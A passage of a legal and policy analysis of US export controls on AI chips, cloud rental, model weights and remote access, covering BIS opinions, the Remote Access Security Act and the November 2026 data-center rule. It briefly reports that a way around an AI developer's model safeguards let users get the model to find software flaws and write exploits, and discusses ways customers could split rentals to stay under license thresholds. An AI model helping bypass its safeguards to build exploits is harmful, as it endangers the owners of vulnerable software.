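US rules already restricted remote use in one case. An existing license exception let companies ship certain computers abroad without applying for a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, "either physically or computationally." BIS confirmed that this condition still applied when the new owner used the computer to provide a service. The United States had in effect kept some control over who could log in to a computer after it was exported. But BIS then decided that the condition did not apply to a cloud that drew on many machines at once, if nobody could tell which machine a given customer was using. Enforcing the condition there would have restricted access to other computers it had never covered.

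That was sensible for the service the company had described, but AI companies rent chips differently today. A customer training a large model usually reserves particular servers for weeks or months, and the operator knows which ones. BIS had warned that its answers depended on the facts in the company's letters and that different facts might lead to different obligations. An operator that leased a whole hall of chips to one customer therefore could not be sure that the 2009 answer covered it, though the central point, that the operator ships nothing, applied equally.

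### What the letter left forbidden

A separate section of the EAR still limited providers. It restricts what "U.S. persons" may do anywhere, even when no controlled item is involved. In 2009, it required them to get a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS expressly applied this rule to cloud computing.

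Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. But a provider that could not see its customers' programs would seldom have such knowledge, and BIS did not tell providers to check. A provider that knew of a customer's missile project also had to consider where the customer was working, but the customer's nationality was irrelevant if he or she was working outside the listed countries. BIS added that Treasury sanctions might separately forbid services to some places and people.

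The restriction applies to Americans who give the help, whatever machine is involved. A Malaysian company with Malaysian staff could therefore own the same chips and serve the same customer without being subject to it.

### Foreign technicians and software in the cloud

BIS extended its reasoning twice. In 2011 it considered cloud companies whose foreign computer staff might see customers' controlled data. Showing such data to a foreign employee in the United States ordinarily counts as an export. BIS answered that the cloud company did not need licenses for these employees because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the two opinions covered only a limited range of situations and put the burden of compliance on the user of the service. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the logic hard to reconcile with the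 usual idea of an export and thought the second opinion, like the first, had produced "no clear victor."

The other question concerned software that customers used on a seller's server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered an online store offering such programs in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Some of the programs contained encryption that sellers could not export to many foreign governments without a license. BIS decided that no license was necessary, because customers sent data to the program and got processed data back while the program stayed on the server. A foreign ministry could therefore use every function of software that it could not have downloaded without US permission.

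Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a "literalist" view and gave the example of a photo editor. The user does the same things with the editor whether it runs on a distant server or on their own hard drive, though the remote version may lag slightly on a poor connection.

The criticism is fair about the purpose of the rules. The United States restricts advanced chips because of the calculations they can do, and a renter gets those calculations. But the regulations define an export of a physical item as a shipment or transmission, and Congress used similar wording when it rewrote the underlying statute in 2018, so BIS could not easily have treated a rental as a shipment. Renting a chip also differs in substance from owning one. A renter needs neither the chip nor permission to have it, but depends on the operator, who can cut off access in an afternoon.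 A chip that has reached Shenzhen cannot be recovered, and its owner can take it apart, resell it or hand it to an army.

### The warning of May 2025

By 2025, the letter that had reassured a cloud start-up was the legal basis for renting thousands of AI chips at a time. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted Chinese access through third parties, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance instead. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) explained how existing controls on weapons and military intelligence could apply when someone trained an AI model for a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The statement did not withdraw the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

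BIS described three situations in which a license might be needed. The first was selling advanced chips to a cloud provider while knowing that the provider would use them for such training. The second was a provider starting to use chips it already had to train models for such a customer, which BIS suggested could be an in-country transfer. The third was an American supplying support or services for the training, whoever owned the chips.

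The second situation came closest to a rule on renting, since it could apply to chips that had already arrived lawfully and were not leaving. But all three situations were subject to a further condition at the head of the list. The person had to know that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction, or a military-intelligence purpose or user, so training a model for a Chinese customer was not enough by itself.

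A Malaysian operator might have three Chinese customers. The first, a retailer, wants to train a model to recommend shoes, and the operator needs no license. The second, an institute, mentions in its contract that it is training a model to analyze intercepted signals for the Chinese military, and the operator probably does need a license. The third, a commercial laboratory, is training a general chatbot that anyone, including the military, will be able to download. The operator might guess that this model will have a military-intelligence use, but the legal test for "knowing" is awareness of a high probability. An operator that had asked reasonable questions and received ordinary answers could say it had no such awareness. Supporters of chip controls worry most about this third kind of customer.

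BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding facts that would require them to apply for a license, and it referred them to lists of warning signs. It also reminded foreign companies that it could add them to the Entity List for helping to train models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule. This threat went further than the license requirement because BIS didn't have to prove what the company knew.

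The statement was about training, and BIS did not include running a finished model among the three situations. However, the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the agency's guidance also included an alert about the use of US chips to run Chinese models. The firm said the documents were not official rules but showed that BIS would scrutinize advanced chip transactions anywhere, including those between foreign companies. A cautious operator might have turned away Chinese business after reading the documents, though an operator with good legal advice could have kept most of it.

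### Chinese customers in Jakarta, Malaysia and Singapore

In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed "third-party computing" among the parts of the chip supply chain open to China. News reports that year described how companies were using it.

The best-documented arrangement was in Indonesia. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced servers from Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, to a data center in Jakarta. Nvidia had supplied the server maker Aivres, which sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about US$100 million. Each rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for a total of about 2,300. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was the customer for the computing power. It told the newspaper that it did no military research and complied with US export rules.

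On those facts, the arrangement was consistent with the rules at the time. Indosat was not a Chinese company, Indonesia was not on the restricted lists, and renting was not an export. INF Tech would not have broken any US rule by training its models there unless the work had a forbidden end use, and the newspaper did not report one. If Indosat had shipped even one rack to Shanghai, it would have needed a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

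The same newspaper had reported in June 2025 that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet would have taken months and might have attracted attention. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, or around 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. This report also described a way around the purpose of the controls but did not establish a violation.

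Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is a more contested case. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company, which had split off from a Chinese gaming business, had bought about US$2 billion of Nvidia products for its operations in Southeast Asia. At the roughly US$43,000 per chip that Indosat paid, server included, that would be about 46,000 chips, though the real number depends on the models. According to the newspaper, the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around export controls, and the Singapore police were investigating whether it had broken local law. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of chips being diverted.

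The investigation of Megaspeed does not by itself show that the company broke the rules. If it only rented computing power to Chinese customers from its own data centers, it was doing what BIS had allowed since 2009, but sending the chips on to China would have been unlicensed re-export. The original sales may also have required licenses. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers needed licenses from November 2023 even for chips that never left Malaysia or Indonesia. An investigator would therefore have to examine the company's shareholders as well as count its chips.

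Better tracking would help with only part of this problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. A few days earlier, the company had announced that it would require some data center customers outside the United States to install software that can track processors for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Tracking a chip's location can expose smuggling, but it would not have flagged INF Tech's use of chips in Jakarta, because the chips were where Indosat's paperwork would have put them.

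### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to deal with renting directly through the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes as the main authority for US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The 2018 Act gives the government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Senator Dave McCormick's office announced a Senate version of the bill in December 2025 and stressed that the law did not explicitly address remote access (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

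The House text, printed with the floor debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add remote access as a category throughout the statute, including the parts on licensing, enforcement and penalties. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from a location other than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

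The Act would therefore let Commerce require a license for remote access to chips, much as it can now require one for shipping them, but would forbid nothing by itself. The definition covers deliberate, reckless or negligent access, but prosecutors would still have to prove as much intent as they do today. Commerce would also have to keep one committee in each house informed of planned regulations, the risk they addressed and their likely economic effect, though the committees could not veto the regulations.

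With this authority, BIS would no longer need to find a shipment or a change of end user. The 2009 reasoning would no longer apply, and neither would the 2014 reasoning, because the bill covers all controlled items, including software. The authority would also cover chips that never leave the United States. For example, a company in Shanghai that rents a server in Virginia has remote access to it, even though the company receives no export under the 2009 opinion.

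Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who supported the bill, told the House that if "you can't buy it," then "you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored it, argued that the Chinese Communist Party was using the cloud to sidestep controls on physical goods. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, agreed that the gap existed and blamed President Trump for widening it by dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

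Speakers in the debate were less careful about how much power the bill would give Commerce. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, described remote access as access by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and gave examples such as spyware and AI models for automated cyberattacks. The bill isn't limited to those countries or those uses. It refers to "a foreign person," so Commerce could in principle require a license for a German university to use American software in the cloud, if the Secretary found a serious risk. No Commerce Secretary is likely to start with a case like that. But the statute would place few limits on the Secretary, so cloud companies, which sell to customers in almost every country, would have to rely on the Secretary's restraint.

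The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (*Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also had the Senate version. In February the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Senate leaders to give it priority (*Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate*, 2026). In June Lawler tried another way to pass it, proposing an amendment that would add its whole text to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

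BIS wrote the November 2026 rule as a control on the end use of chips, relying on its existing powers over exports, re-exports and transfers rather than waiting for Congress. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judged that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. Providers can still rely largely on the 2009 letter below the rule's threshold and for customers outside the countries it covers.

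At the start of December 2026 the separate Act had not become law, but the defense bill might soon achieve part of its purpose. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for adding a group of chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the measures needed, and that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. As described, that language is narrower than the bill the House passed in January, which would apply to any foreign person and any controlled item, and to computers inside the United States as well as abroad.

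## Rules on model weights trained on exported chips

Under BIS's 2009 letter, a foreign customer that trained a model on rented chips could take the weights home without anyone having an exporter's duties. A nuclear supplier would have a claim in the equivalent case, because US consent rights cover plutonium "produced through the use of" an American reactor. BIS has twice written a similar rule for weights. It dropped the first, a broad rule of January 2025, before enforcing it. The second, from January 2026, is narrower and applies only to licensed sales of certain chips to China.

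### The control on weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for small orders and for companies from eighteen partner countries. It also limited how much computing power most other countries could import.

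The rule also added model weights to the US control list, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach that threshold.

BIS chose to control the weights because a model is useless without them. Developers often publish the rest of a model's design, or rivals can work it out. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards and can instantly send copies anywhere. A single leak might give a terrorist group permanent use of the model, so BIS planned to refuse most license applications. Companies headquartered in the partner countries could receive weights without a license, except in Macau and the embargoed countries, if they met security conditions.

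BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures. It did not restrict smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world.

BIS exempted published weights, however large the model. It knew of no open model that had reached the threshold, and it thought the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. Each time someone published a stronger model, the control would have covered fewer closed models.

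A developer might have tried to stay below the threshold by using one model to write the training data for another. Suppose a laboratory trained a new model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on text from two unpublished models that had taken 5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. BIS would have added the larger of the two earlier figures to the new model's own, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the new weights would have needed a license. The US–UK nuclear agreement similarly applies to plutonium through later rounds of recycling.

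The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet while its weights stayed on the developer's servers. BIS controlled the weights, much as a nuclear supplier controls plutonium made in a reactor it exported, but not remote use of the model, which is comparable to the reactor's electricity.

### Weights from a foreign data center

Weights trained in the United States were American items, so the export rules covered them wherever they went. For weights trained abroad, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which it already used for chips made in Taiwan with American tools. BIS treated a data center as a factory and the chips and servers inside as its "major components". If US rules covered those components, they also covered any weights the data center produced that were above the threshold.

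Suppose a company in Mumbai had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips. It could have used the model itself and sold access to anyone the other US rules allowed. It could also have given the weights to a German company in Berlin, if that company met the security conditions. It would have needed a US license to sell the weights to a Brazilian company, and BIS would probably have refused. Yet it could have published the weights worldwide, including in Brazil and China, without US permission. Nuclear law has no similar exemption for making plutonium available to everyone.

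The Diffusion Rule came closer to the nuclear wording than any other US chip rule has, and in one respect it went further. Nuclear consent rights arise from American supplies that the receiving government has accepted. The Diffusion Rule would have covered weights produced in India on chips made in Taiwan because the Taiwanese factory used American tools, even though neither India nor Taiwan had agreed to that.

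The rule also covered some rentals. To use the main license exception, a chip buyer in a partner country had to promise not to rent companies from outside the partner group enough computing to train a model above the threshold. American cloud companies were now to treat it as a warning sign if the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian company wanted to train such a model on their machines, and to ask whether it planned to export the weights. If it did, the cloud company had to apply for a license or tell the subsidiary that it needed one.

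### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration complained that the rule stifled American innovation. Industry, allies and partners had also protested, according to a later Morrison Foerster briefing. Some allies had reason to object. Poland, for example, is a NATO member but was not among the eighteen partner countries.

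The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. This left companies unsure whether older guidance restated in the rule still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that exporters still needed a license to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091, the worldwide license requirement for chips and several license exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. But the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad covered only items listed under 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything. The November rule instead controls the supply of computing power to certain customers.

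### Weights trained on H200 chips in China

In January 2026, while the Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached conditions on model weights to a different policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. BIS had presumed that it would refuse license applications for these sales, and it now agreed to consider them case by case. The change covered only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of refusal still applied to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example.

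The seller had to certify, among other things, that American customers would not wait longer for chips and that an independent US laboratory would test a sample of each shipment. It also had to show that the computing power sent to China in a given chip model was no more than half of what American customers had received.

Other conditions covered remote use of the chips. The seller had to describe how the Chinese buyer would screen its customers. It also had to list the intended rental customers from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Military and intelligence users and companies on the Entity List could not have remote access.

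If the buyer rented out the chips, the seller had to verify what would happen to the models trained on them. Neither the buyer nor its rental customers could transfer the weights to a user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS". Read literally, this requires both disclosure and authorization, though BIS may have meant that either would be enough. The buyer and its customers also could not give a barred party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

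Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen bought H200s under such a license and rented some to a start-up on the seller's list, which trained a translation model. The start-up could take the model's weights for its own use. It would probably need BIS's authorization to sell a copy to a hospital that was not on the list, and it could not let an army unit use the model, even over the internet.

These conditions were stricter than the Diffusion Rule. They had no minimum number of operations, so they covered even small models. They restricted the use of a hosted model as well as the transfer of its weights. They also had no exception for publishing weights, although some leading Chinese laboratories do so. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot announced its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as an open model in July 2026. A laboratory that did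 the same with a model trained on rented H200s would be transferring the weights to everyone, which is hard to reconcile with a list of approved users.

But the conditions on weights applied only if the buyer or end user rented out computing. A Chinese laboratory that bought H200s for its own use had to keep the chips from military use, though the paragraph on weights did not require it to restrict who received its models. This gap is odd because a laboratory with its own chips is at least as likely as a renter to train a powerful model.

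### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond weights and restricted access to models that the American company Anthropic ran for its customers. In a letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get an individual license before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

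The letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed those safeguards could get a model to find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them.

Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. It therefore shut off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

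Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). He noted in his second letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and on the models' release, according to Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models, eighteen days after imposing it (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

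The legal basis was weak. Commerce relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted users from every country. It also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. That power might cover the models, but it does not settle whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, and BIS opinions since 2009 suggested that it doesn't.

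Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the strongest argument for the government. Inside the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export if it "releases" the technology. Users of Fable never see its weights or code, but a user who asks a model enough questions can train another model on the answers (distillation). Commerce could therefore argue that access eventually releases the model's capabilities.

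The essay argues that this is unconvincing because BIS has held that merely potential access is not a release. Under US rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form a computer runs is also not an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer could be controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

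The essay has the stronger argument under the existing rules. Distillation weakens the comparison with electricity, though, because a competitor can use a model's answers to build a partial copy of it, while nobody can build a reactor out of the electricity one supplies.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. The episode is therefore better evidence that the department was willing to try such a requirement than that the law allows it.

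Commerce's claim did not depend on which chips had trained the models, so it was not a right over a product in the nuclear sense. It was effective in practice because Anthropic held the weights and could cut off every user within a day, without anyone having to trace or recover a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Under the agreement with Japan, by contrast, the United States has to consult before suspending its consent to reprocessing. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI developers negotiate guarantees of access, which would give them something closer to Japan's position.

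### Counting plutonium and copying weights

Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft by comparing the amount of plutonium at a plant with the amount its records say should be there. A similar check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original files would still be in place. The copy would also be easy to carry. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

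The right of return has no real counterpart for model weights either. A buyer that returns plutonium no longer has it, but a company that returned weights could keep a copy. The supplier could demand deletion instead, but could not easily confirm that every copy had been deleted.

Dividing a model between suppliers is harder still. Suppose a laboratory did a quarter of its training on US-controlled chips and the rest on Chinese-made ones. Nuclear accounting could divide plutonium in that proportion, but a quarter of a model's weights is useless, so a supplier has to claim all of the model or none of it. The Diffusion Rule covered the whole model and set no minimum share for the controlled chips, as the US–UK agreement does for major reactor parts.

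Chip factories depend on American, Dutch and Japanese tools. If all three governments required consent for transfers of model weights trained on the resulting chips, the owner of a model might need three approvals for one transfer. Training data could in theory give more governments a claim, since the text may come from dozens of countries. The Diffusion Rule avoided that by excluding the collection and preparation of data from its count of training operations.

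The comparison with plutonium is less awkward because a secret set of weights is worth guarding only until someone publishes an equally capable model. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 browser tasks, while the best closed models did so in about twenty. It did, however, break all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A control on weights can therefore be useful even if it delays their spread by only a year or two.

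### Binding the holder

A supplier can have a useful right over model weights without tracing every copy. If a license forbids a company to pass on the weights, the company breaks that condition by selling them to an unapproved customer, even if no one can find the file afterwards. American law already works this way for other things that people can copy. The Arms Export Control Act requires consent before a buyer passes on American training, and South Korea accepted conditions on nuclear recycling technology that also covered South Korea's own later versions of it.

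The approach suits large AI developers fairly well. Few companies can run tens of thousands of advanced chips for months, so BIS would have few holders to watch. A developer's contracts, staff or investors might expose a forbidden sale. Most importantly, developers will want more chips next year, and BIS can cut them off. A power company that already has its reactor and fuel depends less on its supplier's goodwill.

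A consent requirement works badly against a thief, who has made no promise and may need nothing from the United States. Once a copy of the weights has been stolen, punishing the company that lost it doesn't bring them back under control. This is why the Diffusion Rule heavily emphasized security before a transfer and made refusal BIS's default response to most requests.

It is also difficult to prove which chips trained a model, which matters most for the January 2026 conditions because they depend on that fact. A Chinese cloud company might keep licensed H200s in one hall and Chinese-made chips in the next. The weights file does not normally show which chips were used, so a customer accused of passing on restricted weights could say it had trained them on the Chinese-made chips. The operator's records could settle the matter. BIS said it would routinely check sellers' certifications by whatever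 methods it thought appropriate, but it would need the operator's help to examine a training log in Shenzhen, and probably permission from the Chinese government, which is not a party to the license.

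## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

The rule that repealed the worldwide control on model weights also requires a license for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterwards. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the department relied on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual prior comment period.

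The rule (91 FR 74970) is 132 pages long, but the requirement on data centers is in one new section of the EAR, 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to keep companies in arms-embargoed countries from training and running advanced models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks, espionage or disinformation. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because a presidential order adopted it.

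### When a data center's chips need a license

Section 744.24 requires a license to export a chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the person doing so has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data center in any foreign country that provides significant computing power to certain customers. Renting out chips does not itself require a license. Selling chips to a data center in Virginia is not an export, so on this wording a company in Shanghai can still rent any number of chips in Virginia.

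The section covers the advanced chips under 3A090 in US rules and the computers and circuit boards under 4A090, according to Morrison Foerster. It also covers servers that contain these chips but appear elsewhere on the control list because they encrypt data, along with related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a processor.

US rules usually apply to a foreign-made product only if American parts make up at least a set share of its value. This section has no such minimum. Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a US$300,000 machine that contains US$60,000 of covered American chips. US rules would not normally cover its sale to Japan, because the American share is only 20 percent. But the seller needs a license if it knows that the machine will help serve a large Chinese customer.

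As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and it is judged at the time of the transaction. If a dealer sells chips to a hosting company in Osaka that plans to serve Japanese banks, and the company takes on a Chinese customer a year later, the dealer has not broken the rule. But BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly, so a dealer that asked no questions would have a weak defense.

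A customer counts if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so companies headquartered there count as well. The location of the customer's staff makes no difference. A Chinese game company's subsidiary in Singapore counts, but a Japanese company does not, even if one of its engineers logs in during a trip to Shanghai.

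Computing power can also reach these companies indirectly. If a Singaporean broker rents chips in Osaka and gives the accounts to a Beijing laboratory, the chips are serving the laboratory. The computing is also "for" the laboratory if a Malaysian contractor trains a model on its behalf, even though nobody at the laboratory logs in.

The license requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts providing significant computing power to the listed companies, its owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. The Osaka company in the earlier example would have to apply before taking on its Chinese customer.

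BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on shipping most of the same chips to China. If a Shanghai laboratory applied to import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, BIS would presume refusal, but it would not do so for an application to let the laboratory remotely use Blackwell chips in Osaka.

### How many chips reach the threshold

"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

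The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, enough to fill 95 servers of eight chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips when it announced the AI Diffusion Rule, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. That matches the H100, which does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second (1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000, so 300 of them reach the threshold. Four racks are just under the threshold, and adding a fifth exceeds it. At the price Indosat paid in Jakarta, 300 chips would cost about US$13 million with their servers. Indosat's 2,300 chips total about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

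TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A laboratory that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets over 300 times as much computing.

The threshold is also low compared with the computing power needed to train the largest models. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. So the new rule affects Chinese companies that are a long way from training a model of that size.

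The rule is less clear about whose chips an operator should add together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s in the same hall. Each start-up has about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes it as the total at a data center for "companies" of the listed kind. The word "aggregate" fits the second reading better, and a cautious operator would add all three together.

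An operator must also count its "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy each other's data as a unified whole. If a company serves the same Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka, neither site reaches the threshold alone, but if the sites are linked, their combined total is 15.8 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

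A customer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between distant sites are slow. It would work much better for running a finished model, because each copy needs only a few chips and the copies don't have to communicate. The threshold is therefore a better barrier to training models than to running them, although BIS wants to restrict both. If the customer connected the ten sites itself, BIS might argue that they had become linked data centers, but each operator would know only about its own 700 chips.

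The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS does not think these pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on what the chips are doing, which an operator often cannot see. A Chinese retailer might rent 1,000 H100s and use 600 to recommend products and 400 to train a chatbot. If only the chatbot's chips count, the retailer is at 6.3 million TPP and the operator needs no license. If the retailer then moves another 400 chips to the chatbot without telling the operator, it goes over the threshold even though it has rented no more chips.

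### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Some data centers were already above the threshold on the day BIS published the rule. To continue the service, they must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. An application still under review on that date would not be enough.

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 3,000 H100s. A Shanghai laboratory rents 900, a Chinese game company's Singapore subsidiary rents 200, and a Beijing retailer uses 300 only for recommendations. The other 1,600 serve Malaysian and Japanese companies. The operator would have to use its customer list to work out which chips count. It would leave out the retailer's chips and count the 1,100 rented by the laboratory and the subsidiary, or about 17.4 million TPP. It could apply for a license, end both contracts, or take back about 345 of those chips to get under the threshold.

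The provision treats an operator that carries on past the deadline somewhat differently from one that ships chips without a license. BIS warns that the operator that carries on will "face future export restrictions". This is probably because nothing that US rules ordinarily regulate happens on the deadline. The chips arrived long ago, and neither their use nor their user has changed, so there is no export, re-export or transfer to license. BIS can still deny the operator its next generation of chips. That is a serious threat to a company that rents out computing, because customers lose interest in old hardware within a few years.

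The table applies the section to data centers outside the five countries that now need a license for other reasons. It excludes weapons and military-intelligence work, which other rules restrict.

| Situation | Result under section 744.24 |
|---|---|
| A dealer ships 1,000 H100s to Osaka, knowing that they will serve a Shanghai laboratory | The dealer needs a license before shipping |
| An Osaka data center that serves local banks starts renting 1,000 H100s to the laboratory in January 2027 | The owner or operator needs a license before starting |
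| An Osaka data center has rented 1,000 H100s to the laboratory since 2025 | It needs a license by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| An Osaka data center rents 700 H100s to the laboratory and has no other listed customers | No license |
| A Shanghai retailer rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka only to recommend products | No license |
| A data center in Virginia rents 1,000 H100s to the laboratory | No license |

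### Five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of the five. BIS requires this because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The requirement depends on the destination, so a Malaysian company needs a license for new chips even if all its customers are Malaysian. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had a conditional 30-day grace period.

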